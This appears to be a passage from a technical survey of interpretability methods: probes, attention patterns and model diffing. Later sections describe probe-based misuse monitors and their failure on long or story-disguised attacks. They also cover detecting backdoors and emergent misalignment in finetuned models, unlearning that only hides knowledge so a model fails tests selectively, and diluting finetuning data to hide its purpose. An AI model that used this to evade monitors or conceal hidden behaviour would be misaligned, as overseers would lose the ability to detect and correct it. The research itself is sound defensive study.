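
A p-value below 0.05 requires the trained model to beat at least 96 of the 100 copies.

One set of probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the average activations in each layer. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, which researchers would normally report as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers came closer. A random network still gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different vectors, so a probe can learn from its training labels which one is positive.

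For parts of speech, probes on the trained model clearly beat probes on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, but much of it is available from the words themselves and remains after passing through random layers, so finding it there is little evidence that those layers computed it.

The comparison can also support a probing result. In another experiment, Meloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from how Pythia-160M, a small language model, represented their names. The word vectors that enter the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and clearly better by the final layers. The model seems to add some geographical structure, but comparing the probe with guessing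 would have greatly exaggerated how much.

These were full linear probes. A one-neuron probe would probably find less in a random network, because such a network spreads the information about each word over many activations.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can find real information that the model computed during training and no longer needs at that point in the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this by removing what the probe had found. They trained a linear probe for a property and projected the activations so that nothing remained along the directions it used. For a single direction w of length 1, the new activations are

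x′ = x − (w · x)w

so w · x′ is zero. A new probe can often find the property along other directions, so they repeated the process until a linear probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they gave the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. They also removed the same number of random directions, since any large change might do damage.

BERT's accuracy at predicting the word at each position was about 94% before they removed anything:

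| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

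Removing part-of-speech information from BERT did much more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information to predict words. Probes could also find where phrases start and end, but removing that information did no harm. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing a property, but the full comparison covered only six properties, so this is weak evidence of a general rule.

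The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. To remove them, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions, nearly the whole activation space, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. When they gave the model the correct grammatical labels back and retrained its last step, accuracy returned only to 74%, so they had probably removed other information too.

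In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the experiment was repeated with the word hidden, as in BERT's normal training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when the word is hidden. It may also use them in an earlier layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The experiment shows that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information, but it can't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries.

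### Do SAE features make better inputs?

A sparse probe can use features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. If those features match the model's concepts better, the probe should need fewer training examples and be more accurate on unfamiliar text.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines applied five standard methods to the model's ordinary activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

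They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, first choosing from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together. This is the choice a practitioner faces. If they had picked the best of many SAE probes by test score, some would have looked good by luck.

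With plenty of clean data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not improve the average with as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better with corrupted labels and often did worse on altered text. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but 0.64 when the text was translated into French.

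These results seem to conflict with *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 note from Anthropic by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, who trained probes to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons. On synthetic data, probes on SAE features did as well as probes on ordinary activations or slightly better. On prompts written by people, they did slightly worse. SAE features had the clearest advantage when the researchers translated prompts or encoded them in unusual formats, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for ordinary activations.

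Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that a weak baseline explains part of the difference. Anthropic took the maximum of each SAE feature and each residual stream coordinate over the whole prompt. A coordinate has no built-in meaning, so its maximum isn't very informative. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use the whole prompt but limited the baselines to the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

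The larger study is better evidence about whether SAE features usually help, since Anthropic tested one topic and presented its work as preliminary. But Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have Anthropic's data, so they couldn't directly check Anthropic's result on translated prompts. Anthropic had also trained its SAE on extra biology text, which may have given it better features for this task.

The features did help Anthropic find a flaw in its training data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of probe rated almost all of them harmless. Phrases they had found using ordinary activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective. Kantamneni and colleagues also found dataset flaws with SAE features, but could then find the same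 ones with logistic regression. For example, in one dataset, AI-written text usually ended with a full stop and human text with a space.

### Probes as monitors

These objections matter little to someone who only wants to detect a concept. A monitor for harmful requests has to catch them without blocking too many harmless ones, but it doesn't have to use the same information as the model or reveal how the model works. A probe can do this job with little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

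Google now uses probes to detect cyberattacks in its Gemini models, informed by research described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Because attacks are so rare, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Their selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combined error was lower than either achieved alone.

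Anthropic has a similar system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a linear probe combined with a small language model can resist attacks better than the small model alone, with a hundredth of the compute. The two tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of what the other misses. OpenAI also runs classifiers on its models' activations at every token they generate, according to *Rogue AI Agents*.

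The best probes aren't sparse, and many aren't linear. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used more than a million labelled pieces of conversation to train a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, on the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. The network then caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%.

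Kimi K3 did better in other tests. It flagged 0.03% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.56% for the probe, although it classified whole sessions and the probe had to classify every token. Language models were also better at recognising isolated harmful requests when few false alarms were acceptable. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that flags 0.56% of harmless sessions will raise about 56 false alarms for each harmful session. A probe is therefore more useful for deciding which sessions deserve a closer look than for blocking users by itself.

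Probes can also fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that a simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones, because averaging over all the tokens diluted the signal. The probe they selected missed 3% of these attacks, but 42% of those that a language model had disguised as stories. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had beaten Beam's defences, and estimated that their probe would reduce the success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could practise against it might succeed more often.

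For some concepts, the model's output is as informative as a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes that predict when a model will make something up. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected these errors at least about as well as the probes did. Steering the model along the probe's direction did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. The probe's remaining advantage is that it can flag a likely error before the model has written anything, so a system can look up the answer or withhold a reply.

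## What do attention patterns reveal about a computation?

An attention pattern shows which positions a head attends to, but not why it attends to them, what information it moves, or whether the rest of the model uses the result. Some patterns have still led researchers to heads with a recognisable function, and interventions have since confirmed that function for a few of them.

Unlike a probe, an attention pattern needs no labels or extra training, because the model already computes it when processing a prompt. Anyone can plot it as a heatmap over the prompt's words, so it is easy to treat the heatmap as an explanation.

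### Where a head looks and what it moves

A head multiplies the residual stream vector at each position by three matrices, to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The score for position i looking at position j is

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a query. A function called softmax turns the scores into the weights α that make up the attention pattern:

α(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (sum of exp(score(i, m)) over every position m that i can see)

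The head then multiplies each value by an output matrix W and adds up the results:

output(i) = α(i, 1) W v₁ + α(i, 2) W v₂ + …

Queries and keys determine which positions an attention head attends to, while values and the output matrix determine what information it moves. The attention pattern shows how well each query matched each key, but not which features made them match or what information the head moved.

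Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their vectors Wv have lengths of 0.1 and 5. Their contributions then have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5. The second token contributes more than five times as much as the first, although it looks less important in the attention pattern.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. This reversed some earlier conclusions about BERT. Punctuation and the special tokens that mark the boundaries of a text received very large weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short. Common words also had shorter vectors, which reduced their contribution, although a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths were better than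 the weights at identifying which German word matched each English one.

The correction takes little compute and is worth making, but it is incomplete. Two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and later layers may not use a contribution even if it is long.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, two papers reached different conclusions about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Both mainly studied small models that weren't transformers. In these models, a recurrent network called an LSTM processed the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averaged those vectors to make a prediction.

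Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the word's input, and how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For film reviews, the average correlation between attention and sensitivity was 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processed each word separately. They suspected that the LSTM lowered the correlation, because its vector for one word can contain information about all the others.

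Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but gave almost the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model gave the same probability that the review was negative. Jain and Wallace argued that a heatmap of attention weights can't show why the model made a prediction if completely different weights would have produced the same one.

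Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment but objected to the search used in the second. The average film review in the dataset had 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single number. It also set the weights directly for each text, and no trained model had produced them.

They ran a fairer version by training whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. This worked, although the weights couldn't differ as much as in the earlier search. To see whether the new weights were as informative, they gave them to a simple network that looked at each word in isolation and had to use the weights it was given. Its F1 scores were:

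| Task | Equal weights | Original model's weights | Alternative model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

The original weights helped on every task, so they carry information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on two news datasets, a model with equal weights did almost as well as one with learned attention, so we can learn little about attention by changing the weights on those datasets.

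Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction. Trained models with different attention can make the same predictions, which is a problem for that use. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that an explanation can also be one of several plausible accounts. Jain and Wallace's stricter standard is the relevant one for understanding a model's computation, and attention weights alone didn't meet it.

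These results don't transfer directly to current language models. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 attention heads across 126 layers, so no single heatmap captures the whole path from input to output.

### Attention sinks

In many transformers, a large share of the attention goes to a token that means almost nothing. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token, which marks the end of each passage. The separator appeared twice in texts of about 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given it about 1/64 of the total.

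The heads at separator positions attended almost entirely to the separators themselves, so they weren't collecting much information about the whole passage. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply to the current word. In one head, direct objects attended to their verbs, while most words that weren't nouns attended to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators also had very little effect on BERT's output. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues later measured fit this explanation well.

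Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. In today's language models, the sink is usually the first token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. In the 405-billion-parameter version, 78% of the heads did.

Softmax is a large part of the reason attention sinks form. A head's weights have to add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that this forces a sink in a simple task, where an attention layer has to output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If the layer puts weight on ordinary tokens when there is no trigger, it can output zero only by shrinking their values to almost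 nothing, but it needs those values to compute the average at the trigger. So it has to put nearly all the weight on the first token, which has no content in this task. If ReLU replaces softmax, the weights can all be zero and the layer doesn't need a sink.

Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token, which has the shortest value vector.

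They also argue that sinks stop a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. In Gemma 7B, replacing "greatest" with "best" disturbed the vectors at other positions much more when they removed the marker at the start of the text, which normally serves as the sink. However, removing the marker may have damaged the model in other ways. In small models they trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Their better evidence is that models trained on longer texts, which have more tokens to mix, developed more sinks.

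In many models, the sink token also has the massive activations that dominate the first principal component. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the usual link between them in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). Each layer rescales the residual stream before computing attention. At a token with a few enormous values, rescaling shrinks everything else to almost nothing, so the token has nearly the same key in every text and a head can learn to match it by default. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, changing one coordinate of the first token's vector cut its average share of the attention in the next layer from about 0.89 to 0.46, according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026). But massive activations aren't essential for sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with a different rescaling step, its largest activation was 153 instead of 3,818, and it had more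 sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) also concludes that different models form sinks in different ways.

Some newer models largely avoid sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The large open model Kimi K3 uses the same kind of gate in some of its layers, according to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

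Heatmaps from models with gated attention look cleaner, but they can mislead because a head with a closed gate contributes nothing, even if its pattern shows attention to an important word. In an ordinary model, heavy attention to the first token is at least a sign that the head may be idle.

### Tokens that carry other tokens' information

An attention heatmap labels each position with its token, but by the middle layers the vector at that position also contains information that earlier heads have moved there from other positions. A head may attend to a position because of that information rather than the token.

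In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that tends to link places that don't belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. This looks like noise without knowing that an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at that position. The later head was responding to that information. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries, the median was 0.27.

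Nobody could have worked this out from one head's pattern. Adding up the patterns of all the earlier heads would show some routes the information could have taken, but not what travelled along them.

### Induction heads

Some attention patterns closely match familiar linguistic categories. Clark and colleagues tested each of BERT's 144 heads by checking which other word it attended to most. One head identified a direct object's verb with 87% accuracy, compared with 40% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Another identified an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 65% of cases, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system. No single head did well on grammar overall. These results show that the patterns contain grammatical information, but like a successful probe, they don't show that BERT uses it.

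The induction head is the best-known success of studying attention patterns. It helps a model continue a sequence from earlier in the text. If token A was followed by B and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. Researchers can find candidate heads with an induction score, the average attention weight a head gives to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one.

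Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally". It takes two steps:

1. At "Sally", some heads attend to the word before it and record that this is the name of an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", later heads look for a name, and especially the name of an aunt or uncle. They attend to "Sally" and copy it into the prediction.

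The pattern in the second step shows only that "Aunt" attends to "Sally". The heads could be attending to "Sally" because it is the most recent name, because it is a name, or because it came after "Aunt" last time.

To test their account, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores, leaving the information those heads could copy from "Sally" unchanged. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. This is much stronger evidence than the attention pattern, because it shows that the feature affects where the heads attend and that the prediction depends on this effect.

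Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to do so. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads. So a head may have been doing the job even if removing it changes nothing. This evidence comes from a single example that they did not explore further, so it doesn't show how common such compensation is.

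The induction score is also too low for heads that match text less literally, because it counts only exact repetitions. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" earlier in a poem, because the two lines rhyme. Other heads match words across languages or match "aunt" with "uncle".

### Why a head attends

Kamath and colleagues found the features behind the "Aunt Sally" heads by splitting each attention score into parts. They used a sparse autoencoder to write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features. Because the score is a product of a query and a key, it becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus terms for whatever the autoencoder missed:

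contribution of a pair = (strength of query feature) × (strength of key feature) × (how well the head matches the two)

If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the match is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Softmax uses exponentials, so this multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by about 20. Sorting the pairs by how much they add to the score gives a list of reasons the head attended to that position.

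They used this to study how the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. When they replaced the "yellow" feature with "red" in the input to both groups' queries, the first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "yes" to "no". The same heads seem to help check simple sums.

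Other groups are working on the same problem. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the small set of directions that one part of the model writes and a later head uses to choose where to attend. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few interpretable parts.

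The pairs explain an attention score better than an attention weight, because a token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which of those tokens matter most. The method is also limited by the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. In a multiple-choice question, they showed that the model attends to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but these errors kept them from tracing how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

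A head's role on one kind of prompt can also be a small part of what it does. None of the top examples that Luger and colleagues found for the multiple-choice head were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to help the model repeat relevant material from earlier in the text, though they couldn't describe its role precisely enough to test it. Another head, which researchers first studied because it helps measure line length, also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". A head can do unrelated jobs like these without superposition because it can write in many directions, whereas a neuron has only one output vector.

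Both the attention pattern and the feature pairs suggested that the head would respond to any year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

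## What can be learned by comparing two versions of a model?

Model diffing, which here means comparing a model before and after finetuning, can often show roughly what the finetuning changed. The best results so far come from models finetuned on one narrow topic, which are probably much easier to diagnose than most others. When the change shows up in the models' answers, having a language model compare those answers can also work well.

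*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that model diffing may be easier than explaining a whole model. Finetuning uses far less computing power than the original training, so it probably changes only a limited part of what the model does. Many problems also arise at this stage, such as a tendency to flatter users.

### Weights and similarity scores

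The most direct method is to subtract one model's weights from the other's. Minder and colleagues review earlier studies, which found that the weights of finetuned models stay close to the originals and that the upper layers often change most. This supports the idea that finetuning makes limited changes, but it doesn't explain them. A weight has no meaning apart from the activations it multiplies, and a small change to many weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

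Similarity scores compare two models' activations. One common kind measures how similar each model's activations are for each pair of texts, then checks whether the same pairs are similar in both models. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation, so the models don't need to use the same coordinates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that researchers have developed several distance measures for models with different architectures.

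A single similarity score doesn't show what changed between two models, and it can miss important changes. Suppose finetuning gives a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular phrase. On text without the phrase, the two models' activations may be almost identical, giving a score close to 1. Massive activations could also hide other changes if the score gives more weight to directions with more variance.

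### Activation differences on unrelated text

Researchers can learn more by looking at the direction in which activations moved. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran pairs of models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they took the residual stream vector h from the middle layer and computed

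δ = average of (h in the finetuned model − h in the original model)

The text had nothing to do with the finetuning, so δ might have been meaningless. To test this, they inserted a scaled copy of δ into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, and recorded which words it produced. They also steered the finetuned model by adding δ to its activations while it answered unrelated requests.

Both methods revealed the topic of the finetuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. When the researchers steered it with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a cosy cat coffee. Another model, trained on false facts about baking, produced text resembling a baking manual.

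They then tested whether an AI agent could use these clues to work out what each of 33 finetuned models had been trained on. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six on harmful advice, and six to play a game in which they hid a secret word. The last was the cat model. Some agents saw the results from δ, while others could only chat with the original and finetuned models. Another language model graded the agents' answers from 1 to 5. A 2 usually meant that the agent had identified the broad topic or behaviour, while a 4 or 5 required specific details.

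| What the agent could use | Extra prompts allowed | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, especially given that the chat-only agents had ten times as many prompts. It shows that δ contains information that is hard to get by asking questions. But the result may apply more to these 33 models than to finetuning in general. The researchers found few or no traces of ordinary chat training, which covers many topics. Finetuning for a particular field, which is less narrow, left weaker traces.

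The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents slightly better by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the finetuned model's activation along δ with the original model's component. This made three models trained on false facts worse at predicting their finetuning documents. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because its activations had changed so much that replacing them along almost any direction did some damage.

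Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data removed much of the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to the 40,000 about the false facts made a significant difference, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The mixing sometimes weakened the false beliefs as well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the trace may have disappeared because the model had learned less.

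Researchers who build test models can therefore make them more realistic by mixing as much unrelated text into the finetuning data as they can without losing the behaviour they want to study. Someone who wanted to hide the purpose of a finetuning run could do the same. The 91% success rate is best read as evidence that the method works on an easy case.

### The same neuron before and after

A finetuned model starts as a copy of the original, so researchers can compare each neuron with its counterpart to see whether finetuning changed when it fires or what it adds to the residual stream.

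Shone and Dunlap did this with models with backdoors, models that had learned preferences from lists of numbers, and models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely. They found neurons behind the trained behaviours and concluded that finetuning reuses the neurons' existing functions. This fits older evidence that finetuning mostly strengthens or redirects existing abilities. In 2025, Minder and colleagues considered that claim plausible but unproven.

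If finetuning mostly reuses neurons, descriptions of the original model's neurons should remain useful afterwards. A researcher who finds that a neuron has changed could look up what it did before instead of interpreting it from scratch.

Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that look for hidden behaviour in the weights. This helps with backdoors because the weights that implement a backdoor are different whether or not the trigger appears in the text, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the trigger. However, backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are common in narrowly trained test models, so these methods may be harder to use on a model that learned many things at once.

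Their other case study concerns unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. They examined public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Unlearning that works on new questions appears to depend on something like a backdoor. A model that scores lower on a test of dangerous knowledge could therefore have learned when to fail, and comparing neurons can help researchers see how.

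### How a crosscoder compares two models

Instead of comparing neurons, a crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a single strength f on a given input but two directions, one for each model. For an original "base" model and a version finetuned for chat, the crosscoder approximates the activations as

base activation ≈ b(base) + f₁ d₁(base) + f₂ d₂(base) + …

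chat activation ≈ b(chat) + f₁ d₁(chat) + f₂ d₂(chat) + …

where each b is a constant vector. In the original version, training minimises

squared error (base) + squared error (chat) + λ × sum of fⱼ × (length of dⱼ(base) + length of dⱼ(chat))

As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the last term is a sparsity penalty, and the constant λ sets how much it matters. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, the penalty should shrink its base direction to nothing. Researchers therefore classify latents by comparing the lengths L of their two directions:

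score = ½ × (1 + (L(chat) − L(base)) / the larger of the two lengths)

A latent scores 0.5 if its base and chat directions have equal lengths, 1 if it has no base direction, and 0 if it has no chat direction. Minder and colleagues called a latent "chat-only" if it scored at least 0.9 and "shared" if it scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The chat-only latents may not all represent concepts that the model learned during finetuning.

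### Differences that the penalty creates

Minder and colleagues found two ways the sparsity penalty can make a latent look chat-only even when its concept is present in both models.

In what they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak but real base direction. Suppose a latent has a strength of 1 whenever its concept is present, and the concept contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat model and 0.8 to the base model. Its score should be ½ × (1 + 1.2/2) = 0.8, which is too low for a chat-only latent. But for a contribution of length c, training chooses the length L that minimises

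(c − L)² + λL

The best choice is L = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0, so the score is 1. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses different latents to represent the same concept in each model. A shared latent with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum in the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together, with the same strength and length, also add 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions matched exactly.

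To detect both problems, they checked how much of a supposedly chat-only latent was present in the base model. For each latent, they found the number β for which β × f × d(chat) best matches the base model's activations over many inputs. They did the same for the chat model, then divided the base model's β by the chat model's. For example, if the values are 0.72 and 0.9, the ratio is 0.8, so the latent is nearly as useful for describing the base model as the chat model. A latent specific to the chat model should have a ratio near zero.

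They then computed separate ratios for the crosscoder's reconstructions and its errors. If the latent's contribution appears in the base model's error, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents already represent the concept.

They applied this test to a crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To pass, a latent needed a ratio below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions. Most of the crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed. The latents most affected by these problems were also the hardest to interpret.

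The fix was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of inputs, about 100 per token on average. This rule does not directly push short directions to shrink to zero. It also discourages duplicates, because two latents for one concept take up two places instead of one. Most of the chat-only latents in the new crosscoder passed the test.

### Do the remaining differences matter?

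Minder and colleagues also tested whether chat-specific latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chat directions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own.

The researchers ranked 3,176 latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder by their scores for chat-specificity. Near the start of a response, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. In the original crosscoder, latents with higher scores did no better than those with lower scores. But when the researchers ranked its latents by the new ratios instead, the top half did nearly as well as the top half from the BatchTopK crosscoder. The original crosscoder had therefore also captured useful differences, but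 ranking by the usual score did not identify them.

Many of the chat-specific latents were easy to interpret. One fired strongly on "When were you scared?" and much more weakly on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to questions about the model's own experiences. Another fired when a user stated something false. Several others were related to refusals, including one that fired on a hostile remark about French people but not at all on a question about building a bomb.

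About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. To check whether these tokens mattered, the researchers used the chat model's activations at those positions and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. Much of the difference between the two models therefore seems to be concentrated at these few positions.

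Even with all of its latents, the crosscoder closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response. Over whole responses it closed only 59%, and the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct was slightly more useful than the part it reconstructed. The main experiments also covered only the middle layer of one small model, although the researchers saw similar artefacts in Llama 3 models and in models trained for reasoning and medicine.

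### Comparing models through words

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to compare a Claude model with its base model. The lens gives a ranked list of words for each activation. Because a base model and its finetuned version share a vocabulary, researchers can compare these lists without matching individual directions. A crosscoder, by contrast, has to learn a shared dictionary.

In one prompt, a user reported that a dose of Tylenol had taken all their pain away. In the middle of that sentence, the finetuned model's top words included "unsafe" and "dangerous" when the dose was dangerously high, and "safe" when it was normal. The base model's top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses. Across nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, words such as "sorry" and "grief" also tended to rank higher in the finetuned model while it was still processing the user's message. Both models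 gave similar replies, so comparing only the replies would not have revealed these differences.

A plausible reason is that a model finetuned to reply no longer has to predict the user's next word, as a base model does, so it can use the positions in the user's message to prepare its answer.

Another experiment forced the finetuned model to begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" then ranked highly in the J-lens, much higher than in the base model. The finetuned model still went on to defend the option in 88% of cases.

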